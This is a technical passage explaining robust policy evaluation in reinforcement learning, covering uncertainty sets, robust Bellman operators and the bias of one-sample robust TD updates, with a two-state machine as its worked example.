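# Robust and standard policy evaluation: why worst-case value functions are harder to learn from data

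## What do standard and robust policy evaluation estimate?

Policy evaluation means estimating how much reward a fixed rule of behaviour will collect over time, without trying to improve the rule. It is a basic problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions made in sequence, and many methods for finding good rules solve it repeatedly. Standard policy evaluation estimates the reward in the environment that produced the data, while robust policy evaluation estimates it in the worst environment within some stated distance of that one. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a treatment rule meant for hospital A when the only records come from hospital B. The standard value describes how the rule would do in B. Someone responsible for patients in A might prefer a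 figure that still holds if A differs somewhat from B.

### The standard problem

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, rewards, a distribution over starting states, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Together, the transition probabilities form the transition kernel. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. Policies can depend on the full history, but those evaluated here depend only on the current state.

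The value function V gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted reward:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s ]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. It keeps the sum finite and sets the effective horizon of the evaluation, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

Splitting off the first step turns the infinite sum into the Bellman equation. Write r(s, a) for the expected immediate reward (and suppose, as most of the literature does, that it depends only on s and a). Then

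V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This is one linear equation per state, so anyone who knows the kernel can find V by solving a linear system.

A machine with two states makes a convenient test case. While it is up, it pays 1 per step and stays up for the next step with probability p = 0.9. Otherwise it goes down for good and pays 0. There is only one action, so the policy drops out of the picture. With γ = 0.9 the value of the down state is 0, and the value of the up state satisfies V(up) = 1 + γp V(up), which gives

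V(up) = 1/(1 − γp) = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26

When nobody knows the kernel, the values have to come from observed transitions. The classical method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, due to Sutton (1988). Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, describe its simplest form, TD(0), for values that are a weighted sum of features. With one table entry per state it comes down to the following update after each transition from s to s′ with reward r:

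V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is a small step size, and r + γV(s′) is the target the estimate moves towards. A single target is noisy because it depends on which next state occurs, but it is right on average. Suppose the estimate for the machine is already at the correct value, 5.26. The machine survives with probability 0.9, which gives a target of about 5.74, and fails with probability 0.1, which gives a target of 1. The average target is again 5.26, so the updates do not systematically push the estimate away from the correct value. This relies on the Bellman equation being linear in the transition probabilities.

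### From one environment to a set of them

Robust evaluation keeps the states, actions, rewards and policy of standard evaluation but allows the kernel to vary. The kernel that generates the data, in a simulator or a real system, is called the nominal kernel, P₀. The evaluation covers every kernel in an uncertainty set around P₀. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual choice of set, a ball around P₀ whose shape depends on a measure of distance between probability distributions and whose size is given by the radius δ.

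People use such a set for two reasons. The first is statistical error. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observe that solutions to decision problems can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of those probabilities are often poor. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, takes the uncertainty set to be a confidence region around an estimated kernel, and this region shrinks as data accumulate. The second reason is that the policy will run in a different environment from the one that produced the data, as when engineers train a controller in simulation and then install it in a robot. In that case δ is a judgement about how far the two environments might differ, and collecting more data from P₀ does not make it smaller. Shi and colleagues have this second case in mind, and they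 fix δ in advance.

Every kernel P in the set gives the policy an ordinary value function V_P. The robust value function takes the lowest of these at each starting state:

V_rob(s) = min over P in the uncertainty set of V_P(s)

Without further structure, this is a search over entire kernels, and Yang and colleagues note that solving robust MDPs can then be NP-hard. Almost everyone assumes a structure called rectangularity. A set is (s, a)-rectangular if each state-action pair has its own set of next-state distributions and any combination of choices from these sets is allowed. An s-rectangular set needs this freedom only between states, so the distributions for two actions at the same state may depend on each other. Iyengar explains the assumption by imagining an adversary who picks the transition probabilities and whose choice at one state-action pair must not limit the choices available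 later. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the contractive operators used below do not exist for sets that tie different states together. The definitions that follow are for the (s, a)-rectangular case.

Rectangularity breaks the search into small pieces. At each state-action pair the only thing to compute is the smallest expected next-state value over that pair's own set:

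W(V) = min over q of Σₛ′ q(s′) V(s′)

This worst-case expectation often goes by the name "support function" in papers. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, work with costs instead of rewards, so their version is a maximum. Replacing the ordinary expectation in the Bellman equation with W(V) gives the robust Bellman operator, B:

B(V)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ W(V) ]

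with W(V) taken at the pair (s, a). How to calculate W(V) depends on the shape of the set.

Now put a total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the machine's transition probabilities. The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With only two possible next states this is simply the difference in the survival probability, so the ball contains every survival probability from 0.8 to 1. Being up is worth more than being down, hence the worst case is 0.8, and

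V_rob(up) = 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 1/0.28 ≈ 3.57

Changing a one-step probability by 0.1 removes about a third of the value because the change applies again at every step. The ball around the down state's transition probabilities also contains kernels that repair the machine with probability up to 0.1, but repairs can only raise the value, so the worst case has none and the down state keeps its value of 0. The span, which is the largest entry of the value function minus the smallest, therefore also falls from 5.26 to 3.57.

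Iyengar also defines an optimistic value, with a maximum in place of the minimum. For the machine, the best survival probability in the ball is 1, which gives an optimistic value of 10. Although the ball is symmetric around p = 0.9, the robust and optimistic values are far from symmetric around the standard value of 5.26, so their average does not equal it.

Robust evaluation is an optimisation problem even though the policy is fixed, which is why W(V) contains a minimum. Grand-Clément models it as an MDP in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities to minimise the reward. Unlike the standard problem, this one is not a linear system, because the adversary's best kernel depends on V, and V depends on the kernel.

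### Why there is exactly one robust value function

The robust equation V = B(V) has exactly one solution. This isn't obvious, because the equation is nonlinear, but the argument is short.

Take two value functions U and V, and let d be the largest difference between them at any state. Let q be the distribution that attains the minimum in W(V). The same q is available in the minimisation for W(U), and therefore

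W(U) ≤ Σₛ′ q(s′) U(s′) ≤ Σₛ′ q(s′) V(s′) + d = W(V) + d

Swapping U and V gives the reverse bound, so W(U) and W(V) differ by at most d. The operator B multiplies these quantities by γ and averages them over actions, so B(U) and B(V) differ by at most γd at every state.

An operator with this property is a γ-contraction, with the same γ as in the standard problem. The equation V = B(V) cannot have two different solutions, because applying B would have to both preserve and shrink the distance between them. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists and that repeatedly applying B converges to it from any starting guess. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Starting from zero, the estimate of the machine's robust value is 1, 1.72, 2.24 and 2.61 after the first four rounds and 3.44 after ten, and it converges to 3.57.

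What remains is to check that this solution, call it V*, really is the worst-case value. Pick any kernel P in the uncertainty set. A standard Bellman update with P gives at least as much as B does, since B uses the minimum, so the update can only raise V* or leave it where it is. Repeating the standard update leads to V_P, and the values never fall on the way, so V* ≤ V_P. For the other direction, take the minimising distribution at every state-action pair and assemble them all into one kernel. Rectangularity is what guarantees that this assembled kernel belongs to the set. A standard update with it leaves V* unchanged, which makes V* its ordinary value function. So V* is a lower bound on every V_P, and one member of the set attains it at all starting states at once. (This assumes that the minima exist, as they do for closed sets. Iyengar's own proof works with infima and a small margin of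 error.)

Iyengar proves the contraction for general sets of decision rules and obtains the value of a fixed policy as a special case. In work from the same period, Nilim and El Ghaoui give a worst-case recursion for a given strategy over a finite horizon, and a robust Bellman recursion with a unique limit for the discounted control problem. For s-rectangular sets, the minimum has to cover all the actions at a state jointly, but *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) again obtains the robust value as the fixed point of a contracting operator.

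"Worst case" can mean that an adversary picks one kernel for all time or that it picks a new one at every step. Iyengar shows that both give the same value for a stationary policy. In the machine example, an adversary who can vary the survival probability between 0.8 and 1 can do no better than choosing 0.8 every time. Over a finite horizon the two versions can differ, but Nilim and El Ghaoui show for the control problem that, with discounting, the gap between the optimal values vanishes geometrically as the horizon grows.

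When the uncertainty set is known, robust evaluation takes moderately more computation. Iyengar timed robust and ordinary value iteration, which repeats a Bellman update that also optimises over actions, on random problems with 500 states and 10 actions. Both needed a little over 150 iterations, but the robust version took 8 to 9 seconds and the ordinary one under 5. The gap widened with size, and at 2,000 states the times were about 650 and 136 seconds. Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary. The worst-case value function still exists and is unique, and computing it takes about as many iterations, so if it is harder to learn, the reason must lie in the data.

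### Five kinds of uncertainty set

*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) covers five kinds of set that are common in the field. The paper concerns long-run average reward, but the sets are the same for discounted problems.

In a contamination set, the next state follows the nominal kernel with probability 1 − δ and an arbitrary distribution with probability δ. A TV ball allows up to δ of the probability to move to any other states. A chi-square ball limits the sum of squared differences in probability, each divided by the nominal probability, so adding a given amount of probability to a rare outcome uses more of the radius than adding it to a common one. A Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball limits Σ q log(q/P₀), the average log-ratio of the alternative distribution q to the nominal distribution P₀. A Wasserstein ball requires a distance between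 states and limits the amount of probability moved, weighted by how far it moves. It therefore permits large shifts to nearby states but only small ones to remote states.

In the forms just given, the chi-square and KL balls exclude any distribution that gives positive probability to a next state that has zero probability under P₀. The other three can include such distributions. The machine that is down therefore stays down under every kernel in a KL ball, whereas some kernels in the TV ball gave repair a positive probability.

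Simple arithmetic gives the worst case for the machine under each definition, with δ = 0.1 throughout and with a distance of 1 between up and down for the Wasserstein ball:

| Uncertainty set, δ = 0.1 | Lowest survival probability | Robust value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard evaluation) | 0.900 | 5.26 |
| Contamination | 0.810 | 3.69 |
| Chi-square | 0.805 | 3.63 |
| Total variation | 0.800 | 3.57 |
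| Wasserstein | 0.800 | 3.57 |
| KL | 0.743 | 3.02 |

The same δ thus means different things for different sets, so comparing "robust" results at equal radius can mislead. Part of the ordering holds in general. Iyengar notes that the KL divergence never exceeds the chi-square divergence, so the chi-square ball always lies inside the KL ball of the same radius. TV and Wasserstein agree here because the machine has only two states, at distance 1. The scale can also differ for the same set. Yang and colleagues use the L1 distance, which omits the factor of one half in TV, so their radius of 0.2 is a TV radius of 0.1.

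Iyengar prefers KL balls for a statistical reason. In large samples, 2n times the KL divergence between the true and estimated distributions approximately follows a chi-square distribution, where n is the number of observations of that state-action pair. The analyst can therefore choose the radius δ from a confidence level. For the machine, a 95% region has a radius of about 0.019 after 100 observed steps in the up state and about 0.0019 after 1,000. This formula doesn't account for a change of environment, so an analyst worried about one has to justify δ in another way.

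### Other meanings of "robust", and some terms for data

Two related literatures use "robust" in a different sense. Maity and Mitra study resistance to corrupted data, where an adversary replaces the observed reward with an arbitrary value with a small probability. They show that such corruption can make ordinary TD(0) converge to an arbitrary point, and they design a variant that limits the damage. Their corruption model has the same mixture form as the contamination set above, but it applies to the observed rewards, and they still estimate the standard value in one fixed environment. "Doubly robust" estimators belong to off-policy evaluation, where the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Yang and colleagues list them alongside direct, model-based estimates and importance sampling, which reweights the data. Doubly robust estimators combine those two approaches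 so that the estimate can remain sound if one of them is wrong. They too usually estimate a standard value.

The most favourable source of data is a generative model, a simulator that returns independent next-state samples for any chosen state and action. Replacing P₀ with the observed frequencies gives a plug-in estimate of the kernel, and the estimated uncertainty set is centred on this estimate instead of P₀. Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to estimate the desired value to within ε with high probability. In Shi and colleagues' setting, as in most of this literature, all samples come from the nominal kernel. In the machine example with its TV ball, the data therefore come from a machine that survives each step with probability 0.9, while the robust value is that of a machine that survives with probability 0.8.

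## Why do data from one environment not reveal the worst-case value?

If an engineer ran the machine from the up state a million times and averaged the total discounted reward from each run, the result would be very close to 5.26, the standard value. More runs would bring the average closer to 5.26, not to the robust value of 3.57, because none of the runs comes from the worst-case machine.

Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* that, for long-run average reward, estimating values directly from observed trajectories works in the standard problem but fails in the robust one. A simulator helps only if someone can set it to the worst-case kernel. This is possible in a toy environment described in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Moving to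 a lower-numbered state is always better there, whatever the policy, so the worst-case kernel has a closed form and simulated runs under it give the robust value to any precision. In general, according to the paper, the robust value may be intractable to estimate even with knowledge of the true MDP and a simulator.

The engineer's runs are still useful, because either machine could have produced them. Three survivals followed by a failure, for example, can happen on both machines, only with different probabilities. If the engineer knew that the worst-case survival probability was 0.8, they could reweight the runs, multiplying by 0.8/0.9 for each survival and by 0.2/0.1 for the failure, and the weighted average would converge to 3.57. But the engineer doesn't know the worst-case kernel, and finding it is a different kind of problem from averaging.

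### The adversary's control problem

Grand-Clément gives the adversary, often called "nature" in the literature, its own MDP with the same states as the original. At each state, the adversary chooses a next-state distribution from those the uncertainty set allows there, and its reward is minus the expected reward of the policy being evaluated. For any kernel the adversary chooses, its value function is minus the policy's value function under that kernel, so a worst-case kernel is an optimal policy for the adversary. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) had already made the same reduction for uncertainty sets built from r shared factors, where the adversary's MDP has only r states.

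The adversary's problem is still circular in the way noted earlier. Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, characterise the worst-case kernel using the robust values, which are the values under that same kernel.

In the two-state machine, the circularity causes no problem because being up is worth more than being down under every kernel in the set, so the adversary's best choice is always the same. If the down state gave a reward of 1.2 per step instead of 0, being down would be worth more, and the worst machine would be one that never fails. The worst-case kernel would move to the opposite end of the ball, even though the transition data and the ball around them would be unchanged.

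The adversary's choice in one state can also depend on its choices in other states, as we can see by adding a state called "delivery" to the example. From delivery, the next state is either the up state, with a new machine, or a refund that pays 4.5 once and nothing afterwards. Each has nominal probability 0.5, and the adversary may shift up to 0.1 of probability from one to the other. The refund is worth 4.5 under every kernel.

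Grand-Clément gives a version of policy iteration for the adversary. It starts from any kernel, computes the policy's ordinary values under that kernel, switches to the distributions that minimise the expected next-state value, and repeats. The rounds below start from the nominal kernel.

| Round | Survival probability | Probability that the delivery is a machine | Value of a machine | Expected value of what arrives |
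| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal kernel | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.26 | 4.88 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.57 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.57 | 3.94 |

At nominal values, a machine is worth more than the refund, so in round 1 the adversary makes refunds more likely. In the same round it also makes machines less reliable, which lowers their value below 4.5. In round 2 it therefore makes machine deliveries more likely instead, and nothing changes in later rounds.

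Estimating the standard values from data and then perturbing the kernel once against them gives 4.13, which is not the worst case. The standard values lead to the wrong kernel because they rank the states by how good they are under the unperturbed kernel.

A good approximation to the robust values would be enough to find a nearly worst-case kernel. Grand-Clément shows that if an estimate is within ε of the robust value at every state, then under a kernel that is worst for that estimate, the policy's value is within 2γε/(1 − γ) of the robust value. At γ = 0.9 this bound is 18ε, which is loose, but it goes to zero as ε does.

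Robust evaluation is closer to standard policy optimisation than to standard evaluation. Finding the best policy also requires choosing an action at each state using values that depend on later choices, and the Bellman equation for optimisation has a maximum where the robust one has a minimum. Standard evaluation involves no such choice, and its Bellman equation has neither a maximum nor a minimum.

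In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner knows which actions are available and has to find out where they lead. In the adversary's control problem, the actions are next-state distributions, so where they lead is part of their definition. Data are needed to determine which of these actions are available, since that depends on where the uncertainty set lies.

### Known set, unknown centre, unknown set

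An analyst who knows the whole uncertainty set can compute the robust value without data, using either the repeated Bellman updates of the previous section or the adversary's policy iteration.

Usually, the analyst has fixed the shape and radius of the set but does not know its centre, P₀. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) follows a common recipe. It draws N samples from a generative model for every state-action pair, centres the set on the plug-in estimate, and runs robust value iteration. The paper uses this recipe to find a good policy, but it works equally well for evaluating a fixed one. Suppose the machine survives 88 of 100 observed steps. The TV ball of radius 0.1 around 0.88 reaches down to 0.78, which gives a plug-in robust value of 3.36 instead of 3.57. As the number of observed steps grows, the estimated centre approaches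 0.9 and the robust value approaches 3.57. Estimating the centre can also introduce a systematic bias, which the next section discusses.

Data from one environment supply only its transition model, P₀, so they determine the worst-case value only after the analyst chooses the shape and radius of the uncertainty set around P₀.

When nobody can say what the uncertainty set should be, one option is to train the adversary as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts robust Q-learning, which requires an explicit set and has exact worst-case guarantees in small problems, with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which learns the adversary and so avoids specifying a set. According to the survey, the second approach is practical for continuous control but has no formal certificate of robustness. Such a certificate is hard to provide without a stated set, because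 there is no definite worst-case value for the result to match.

### When the algorithm's set is not the intended one

A set can also be wrong because the learner does not know P₀. In *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) start from a confidence region U of perturbations, such as an ellipsoid, whose shape and size the analyst chooses. The uncertainty set consists of P₀ plus any perturbation in U. The result must be a probability distribution, so U must exclude perturbations that push any entry below 0 or above 1. Which perturbations those are depends on P₀, so the paper uses a proxy region Û, which keeps the shape and size and still requires the entries of a perturbation to sum to zero, but drops the limits at 0 and 1.

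Their robust TD update adds a correction to the ordinary target. Written for rewards and for one-step updates, it is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) + γm(V) − V(s) ]

where m(V) is the smallest value of Σ x(j)V(j) over perturbations x in Û. The sampled next state s′ stands in for the unknown centre, and the correction m(V) needs no samples at all. If Û is a ball of radius δ in ordinary Euclidean distance, m(V) is −δ times the length of the vector V after subtracting its mean.

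The price is an error that more data cannot remove. Let β be the largest L1 distance from a point of Û to the nearest point of U. Replacing U with Û changes the worst-case expectation by at most β times the largest absolute value in V. For their robust Q-learning, Roy and colleagues prove convergence when γ(1 + β) < 1, with a relative error of at most

γβ / (1 − γ(1 + β))

The TD result has the same form, except that β is multiplied in both the condition and the denominator by an extra factor for the weights that spread each update over earlier states. If every P₀ is far enough from the limits, compared with the size of the region, then β = 0 and the method converges to the exact robust value. Without the correction, the ordinary updates can end up arbitrarily far from the robust values, according to the paper.

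In the machine example, dropping the limits of 0 and 1 on probabilities makes no difference in the up state, because a TV ball of radius 0.1 around 0.9 stays within them. In the down state, the nominal repair probability is 0, and the proxy region allows it to be −0.1. Solving the proxy equations gives a value of −4.74 for the down state and 0.53 for the up state, although the machine's rewards are never negative, so its value cannot be negative under any valid kernel. Here β = 0.2 and γ(1 + β) = 1.08, so the convergence condition fails. With a radius of 0.01, the condition holds. If the extra factor is taken as 1, the bound then allows a relative error of 22%, while the actual error is about 9%. Zero probabilities are common in large models, because most states lead directly to only a few others.

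Li and colleagues give two TD updates that avoid it. The one for a known set is like the update above but minimises over the exact set of perturbations. They have in mind an analyst with offline data who uses the estimated kernel as the nominal one and builds the set around it from statistical bounds. This analyst knows where the limits at 0 and 1 fall.

Their update for an unknown set uses contamination. In its simplest form, and with rewards, the target is

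r + γ [ (1 − δ)V(s′) + δ min V ]

where min V is the smallest entry of the value function. P₀ enters only through the sampled next state, so the learner never has to know it. For the machine with δ = 0.1, the target at the correct value of 3.69 is about 3.99 after a survival and 1 after a failure, and these average to 3.69.

The "unknown set" is only partly unknown in this case. The analyst chooses δ and may also restrict the contaminating distributions to a family that reflects prior knowledge of the deployment environment, so only the centre is unknown. Both updates are correct on average for their respective sets, and much the same argument shows that both converge. The contamination update needs less information because the analyst has chosen a set for which the missing information cancels out.

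### A radius that shrinks and a radius that stays fixed

Li and colleagues' two cases match the two reasons given earlier for having a radius, which are estimation error and a changed environment. At a given sample size, a set built for one reason can look identical to a set built for the other, but the two sets define different targets.

Suppose the observed survival frequency is exactly 0.9 and we use the 95% KL regions from the previous section. After 100 observed steps in the up state, the lowest survival probability in the region is about 0.84, and the robust value is 4.05. The robust value rises to 4.83 after 1,000 steps and 5.12 after 10,000, approaching the standard value of 5.26. When the radius shrinks with more data, the robust value is therefore a cautious estimate of the standard value, and the gap between them disappears. With a TV radius fixed at 0.1, the robust value is 3.57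 regardless of the number of steps.

An analyst may want protection against both sampling error and a change in the environment. With TV distance, the analyst can add the radii for the two, because TV distance satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose the machine survived 88 of 100 steps and the analyst trusts that the true survival probability is within 0.06 of that frequency. Then a ball of radius 0.16 around 0.88 contains the ball of radius 0.1 around the true probability. The larger ball's robust value is 2.84, which is a lower bound on the smaller ball's value of 3.57. More data would shrink the 0.06 but not the 0.1. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the radii of KL balls can't be added this way.

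### Why nominal data cannot choose the fixed radius

Suppose the machine will go to one of two factories. It will survive each step with probability 0.88 in the first and 0.7 in the second, which gives it a value of 4.81 in the first and 2.70 in the second. A TV radius of 0.1 gives a robust value of 3.57, which is a valid lower bound for the first factory but far too high for the second. The training records have the same distribution whichever factory gets the machine, so any rule that computes a radius from those records alone produces the same distribution of radii in both cases, however many records there are.

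*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated hopping robot, though the experiment concerns policy learning and a radius around a learned dynamics model. It used one logged dataset, five radii from 1 to 50 and three levels of noise at test time. A small radius was sufficient at the lowest noise level, but at the highest, a radius of 1 did poorly and raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance. The preferred radius depended on the test noise, which the logged data contained no information about.

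Evidence about the radius has to come from outside the nominal environment. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies repeated decisions based on forecasts. It measures the size of each forecast error relative to the predicted spread and trains the radius to match a high quantile of those scaled errors. This gives the radius a clear statistical meaning, but it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. It also needs outcomes from the setting in which the decisions take effect, which an engineer with only simulator data does not have.

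Another option is to collect data from several environments. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty set made up of mixtures of a finite number of kernels, and the learner can sample from each kernel. For an inventory problem, these might be simulators with low, normal and peak demand. The adversary chooses among mixtures of environments that the learner has sampled, so the set needs no radius. The modeler must still choose which simulators to include, and cannot tell from the sampled data whether the real warehouse matches one of their mixtures.

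What nominal data can do is give the robust value for every radius at once. For the machine and a TV ball, with δ up to 0.9, it is

V_rob(up) = 1/(0.19 + 0.9δ)

The worst-case value falls from 5.26 at δ = 0 to 3.57 at δ = 0.1 and 2.17 at δ = 0.3. If installing the machine costs 4, the investment breaks even at a radius of about δ = 0.067. The engineer has to judge whether the survival probability in the factory could be more than 6.7 percentage points below the one in the records. People who know the factory may be able to answer that.

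## Why is a one-sample update biased in the robust problem?

Given an uncertainty set, the learner has to estimate W(V) from transitions that follow the nominal kernel. An obvious approach, based on TD learning, is to treat the next state observed after each transition as an estimate of the nominal distribution and compute the worst case around it. For a contamination set, this gives the correct answer on average. For the other four sets, it is usually biased, always toward a worst case that is too mild.

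E₀ denotes the expectation over next states drawn from P₀ at a given state and action. The standard TD target is correct on average because E₀[V] is linear in P₀. The observed next state s′ gives an estimate of P₀ that puts all its probability on s′, and the expected value of this estimate is P₀.

Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action when the best actions follow it, has the same property even though its target contains a maximum:

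r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

In Q-learning, the maximum runs over actions at the next state that occurred, so it is a single number for each s′, and its average over next states is still linear in P₀. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) stresses that Q-learning depends on having an unbiased estimate of this average from one sample. In W(V), by contrast, the minimum runs over distributions and sits outside the sum over next states. The learner can't evaluate it one next state at a time, because the worst distribution depends on the whole of P₀. Wang and colleagues and *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) both trace the bias to this loss of linearity.

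In the machine example, the error arises because the adversary can't lower a survival probability below 0. Let v be the value of being up, with the down state worth 0. For a machine with survival probability p, a TV ball of radius 0.1 gives a worst-case expectation of (p − 0.1)v, or 0 if p is below 0.1. A single observation gives an estimate of either 1 or 0 for p. After a survival, the adversary lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.9, so the worst-case expectation is 0.9v. After a failure, the estimate is already 0, so the expectation is 0. If the true p is 0.9, these average to 0.9 × 0.9v = 0.81v, but the correct figure is 0.8v.

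*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the ordinary one-sample target would be an unbiased estimate of the robust target if the next state were drawn from the worst-case kernel. But the data come from P₀, so the learner needs a formula that expresses W(V) in terms of P₀.

### The worst-case expectation as a function of the nominal kernel

Such formulas come from duality, which replaces a minimum over distributions with a maximum over a single number. Shi and colleagues give the TV and chi-square versions, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* gives the KL version, and Xu and colleagues give the other two. The number α ranges from the smallest to the largest entry of V, min(V, α) is V with every entry above α replaced by α, and d is the distance between states.

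| Uncertainty set | W(V) |
| --- | --- |
| Contamination | (1 − δ) E₀[V] + δ min V |
| Total variation | max over α of { E₀[min(V, α)] − δ(α − min V) } |
| Chi-square | max over α of { E₀[min(V, α)] − √(δ Var₀[min(V, α)]) } |
| KL | max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E₀[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ } |
| Wasserstein | max over λ ≥ 0 of { E₀[min over y of (V(y) + λ d(s′, y))] − λδ } |

In a contamination set, the adversary takes the same fraction of every outcome's probability and moves it to the worst state.

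With a TV ball, the adversary can take the same amount of probability from only the best outcomes. The level α separates the outcomes that lose probability from those that keep it. The first term caps each outcome's value at α, and the second subtracts the loss from moving δ of probability from value α to the worst value. For the machine, the best α is v, and the formula gives 0.9v − 0.1v = 0.8v.

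The contamination set therefore lies inside the TV ball of the same radius, as Wang and Zou (2021) note in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. This makes the TV set more conservative, not less as they conclude, because enlarging the set can lower the worst-case value but cannot raise it. The machine is worth 3.57 under TV and 3.69 under contamination.

Without the cut at α, the chi-square formula is the nominal mean minus √δ standard deviations. The adversary reaches this value by shifting probability away from each outcome in proportion to how far its value lies above the mean. For an outcome with a very high value, this shift could remove more probability than the outcome has, and cutting V at α corrects for this. The machine needs no cut. Its next-state value has a standard deviation of 0.3v, so W(V) is 0.9v − √0.1 × 0.3v, or about 0.805v.

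Under KL, the worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. A small λ tilts the distribution strongly towards bad outcomes, and a large λ hardly changes it. The logarithm term is a soft minimum that lies between the worst value and the mean, while λδ adjusts for the size of the ball. At the machine's robust value of 3.02, the best λ is about 2.66, and the tilt raises the odds of failure by a factor of 3.1, from 1:9 to about 1:2.9.

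The Wasserstein formula treats λ as a price per unit of distance. For each next state s′, the adversary may substitute a less valuable state y if the saving exceeds the price of getting there. In the machine example, up and down are at distance 1, the best price is v, and the result is again 0.8v. (The formula is for the simplest Wasserstein distance, which weights probability by distance and not by a higher power of it.)

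Only the contamination formula is linear in P₀ for every V. The TV and Wasserstein expressions are linear when α or λ is fixed, but the best α or λ changes with P₀. The KL and chi-square expressions are nonlinear even with α or λ fixed, because KL has a logarithm outside the expectation and chi-square has a standard deviation.

### Norm balls and penalties

There is a simpler way to write W(V) for some sets. Suppose the set contains all distributions within distance δ of P₀ in some norm, and suppose P₀ is far enough from the limits at 0 and 1 that they don't restrict the adversary. The adversary then adds to P₀ a perturbation x whose entries sum to zero and whose length is at most δ. The part of the expectation that comes from P₀ is the same whatever x is, so

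W(V) = E₀[V] − δ κ(V)

where κ(V) is the most that a perturbation of length 1 can take away. For the Euclidean norm, κ(V) is the length of V after subtracting its mean, which is the correction in the update of Roy and colleagues. For the L1 norm it is half the span of V, so a TV ball of radius δ gives a penalty of δ times the span.

This links robust evaluation to regularisation, which subtracts a penalty from an objective to discourage extreme solutions. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) introduced the equivalence for MDPs. The extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), defines a penalty that depends on the uncertainty set and on both the policy and the value function, hence "twice". It aims to obtain robustness guarantees from learning methods that need less computation. *Efficient Policy Iteration for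 Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) makes the same connection for s-rectangular uncertainty sets that are balls in any Lp norm, and concludes that these robust MDPs are computationally as easy as ordinary ones.

Because κ(V) does not depend on P₀, the learner can use V(s′) − δκ(V) as an unbiased one-sample estimate of W(V). For the machine with a TV ball, the estimate is 0.9v after a survival and −0.1v after a failure, which average to 0.8v. No valid distribution has an expected value of −0.1v, since v is positive and the down state is worth 0. This is harmless when the average of the estimates corresponds to a valid distribution.

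In the down state, the average does not correspond to a valid distribution, which is why the impossible negative value arose earlier. So for TV, the limits of 0 and 1 on probabilities cause all of the nonlinearity. If an algorithm ignores these limits, its update is unbiased but for the wrong uncertainty set. Enforcing them around a single observation gives the right set but makes the update biased.

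With chi-square balls, a one-sample update is biased even far from the limits, because the penalty is √δ times the nominal standard deviation of V, which depends on P₀ and cannot be estimated from a single next state. The same is approximately true of KL balls with a small radius, where the penalty is about √(2δ) standard deviations.

### Why the estimate is too high

For all five sets, W(V) is a convex function of the nominal distribution when V is fixed, and this convexity determines the direction of the bias.

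To see this, take two nominal distributions P₁ and P₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the worst distributions in the balls around them. Mix P₁ and P₂ in some proportion, and mix q₁ and q₂ in the same proportion. For TV, chi-square, KL and Wasserstein, the distance between the two mixtures is at most δ, because these distances are jointly convex: mixing both arguments gives a distance no larger than the mixture of the original distances. The mixture of q₁ and q₂ therefore belongs to the ball around the mixture of P₁ and P₂. Its expected value is the corresponding mixture of the two worst cases, and the minimum over the ball can only be lower. So the worst case at a mixture is no higher than the mixture of the worst cases, which is what convexity means. (For contamination the two are equal. The argument also covers balls in any norm, with or without the limits at 0 and 1.)

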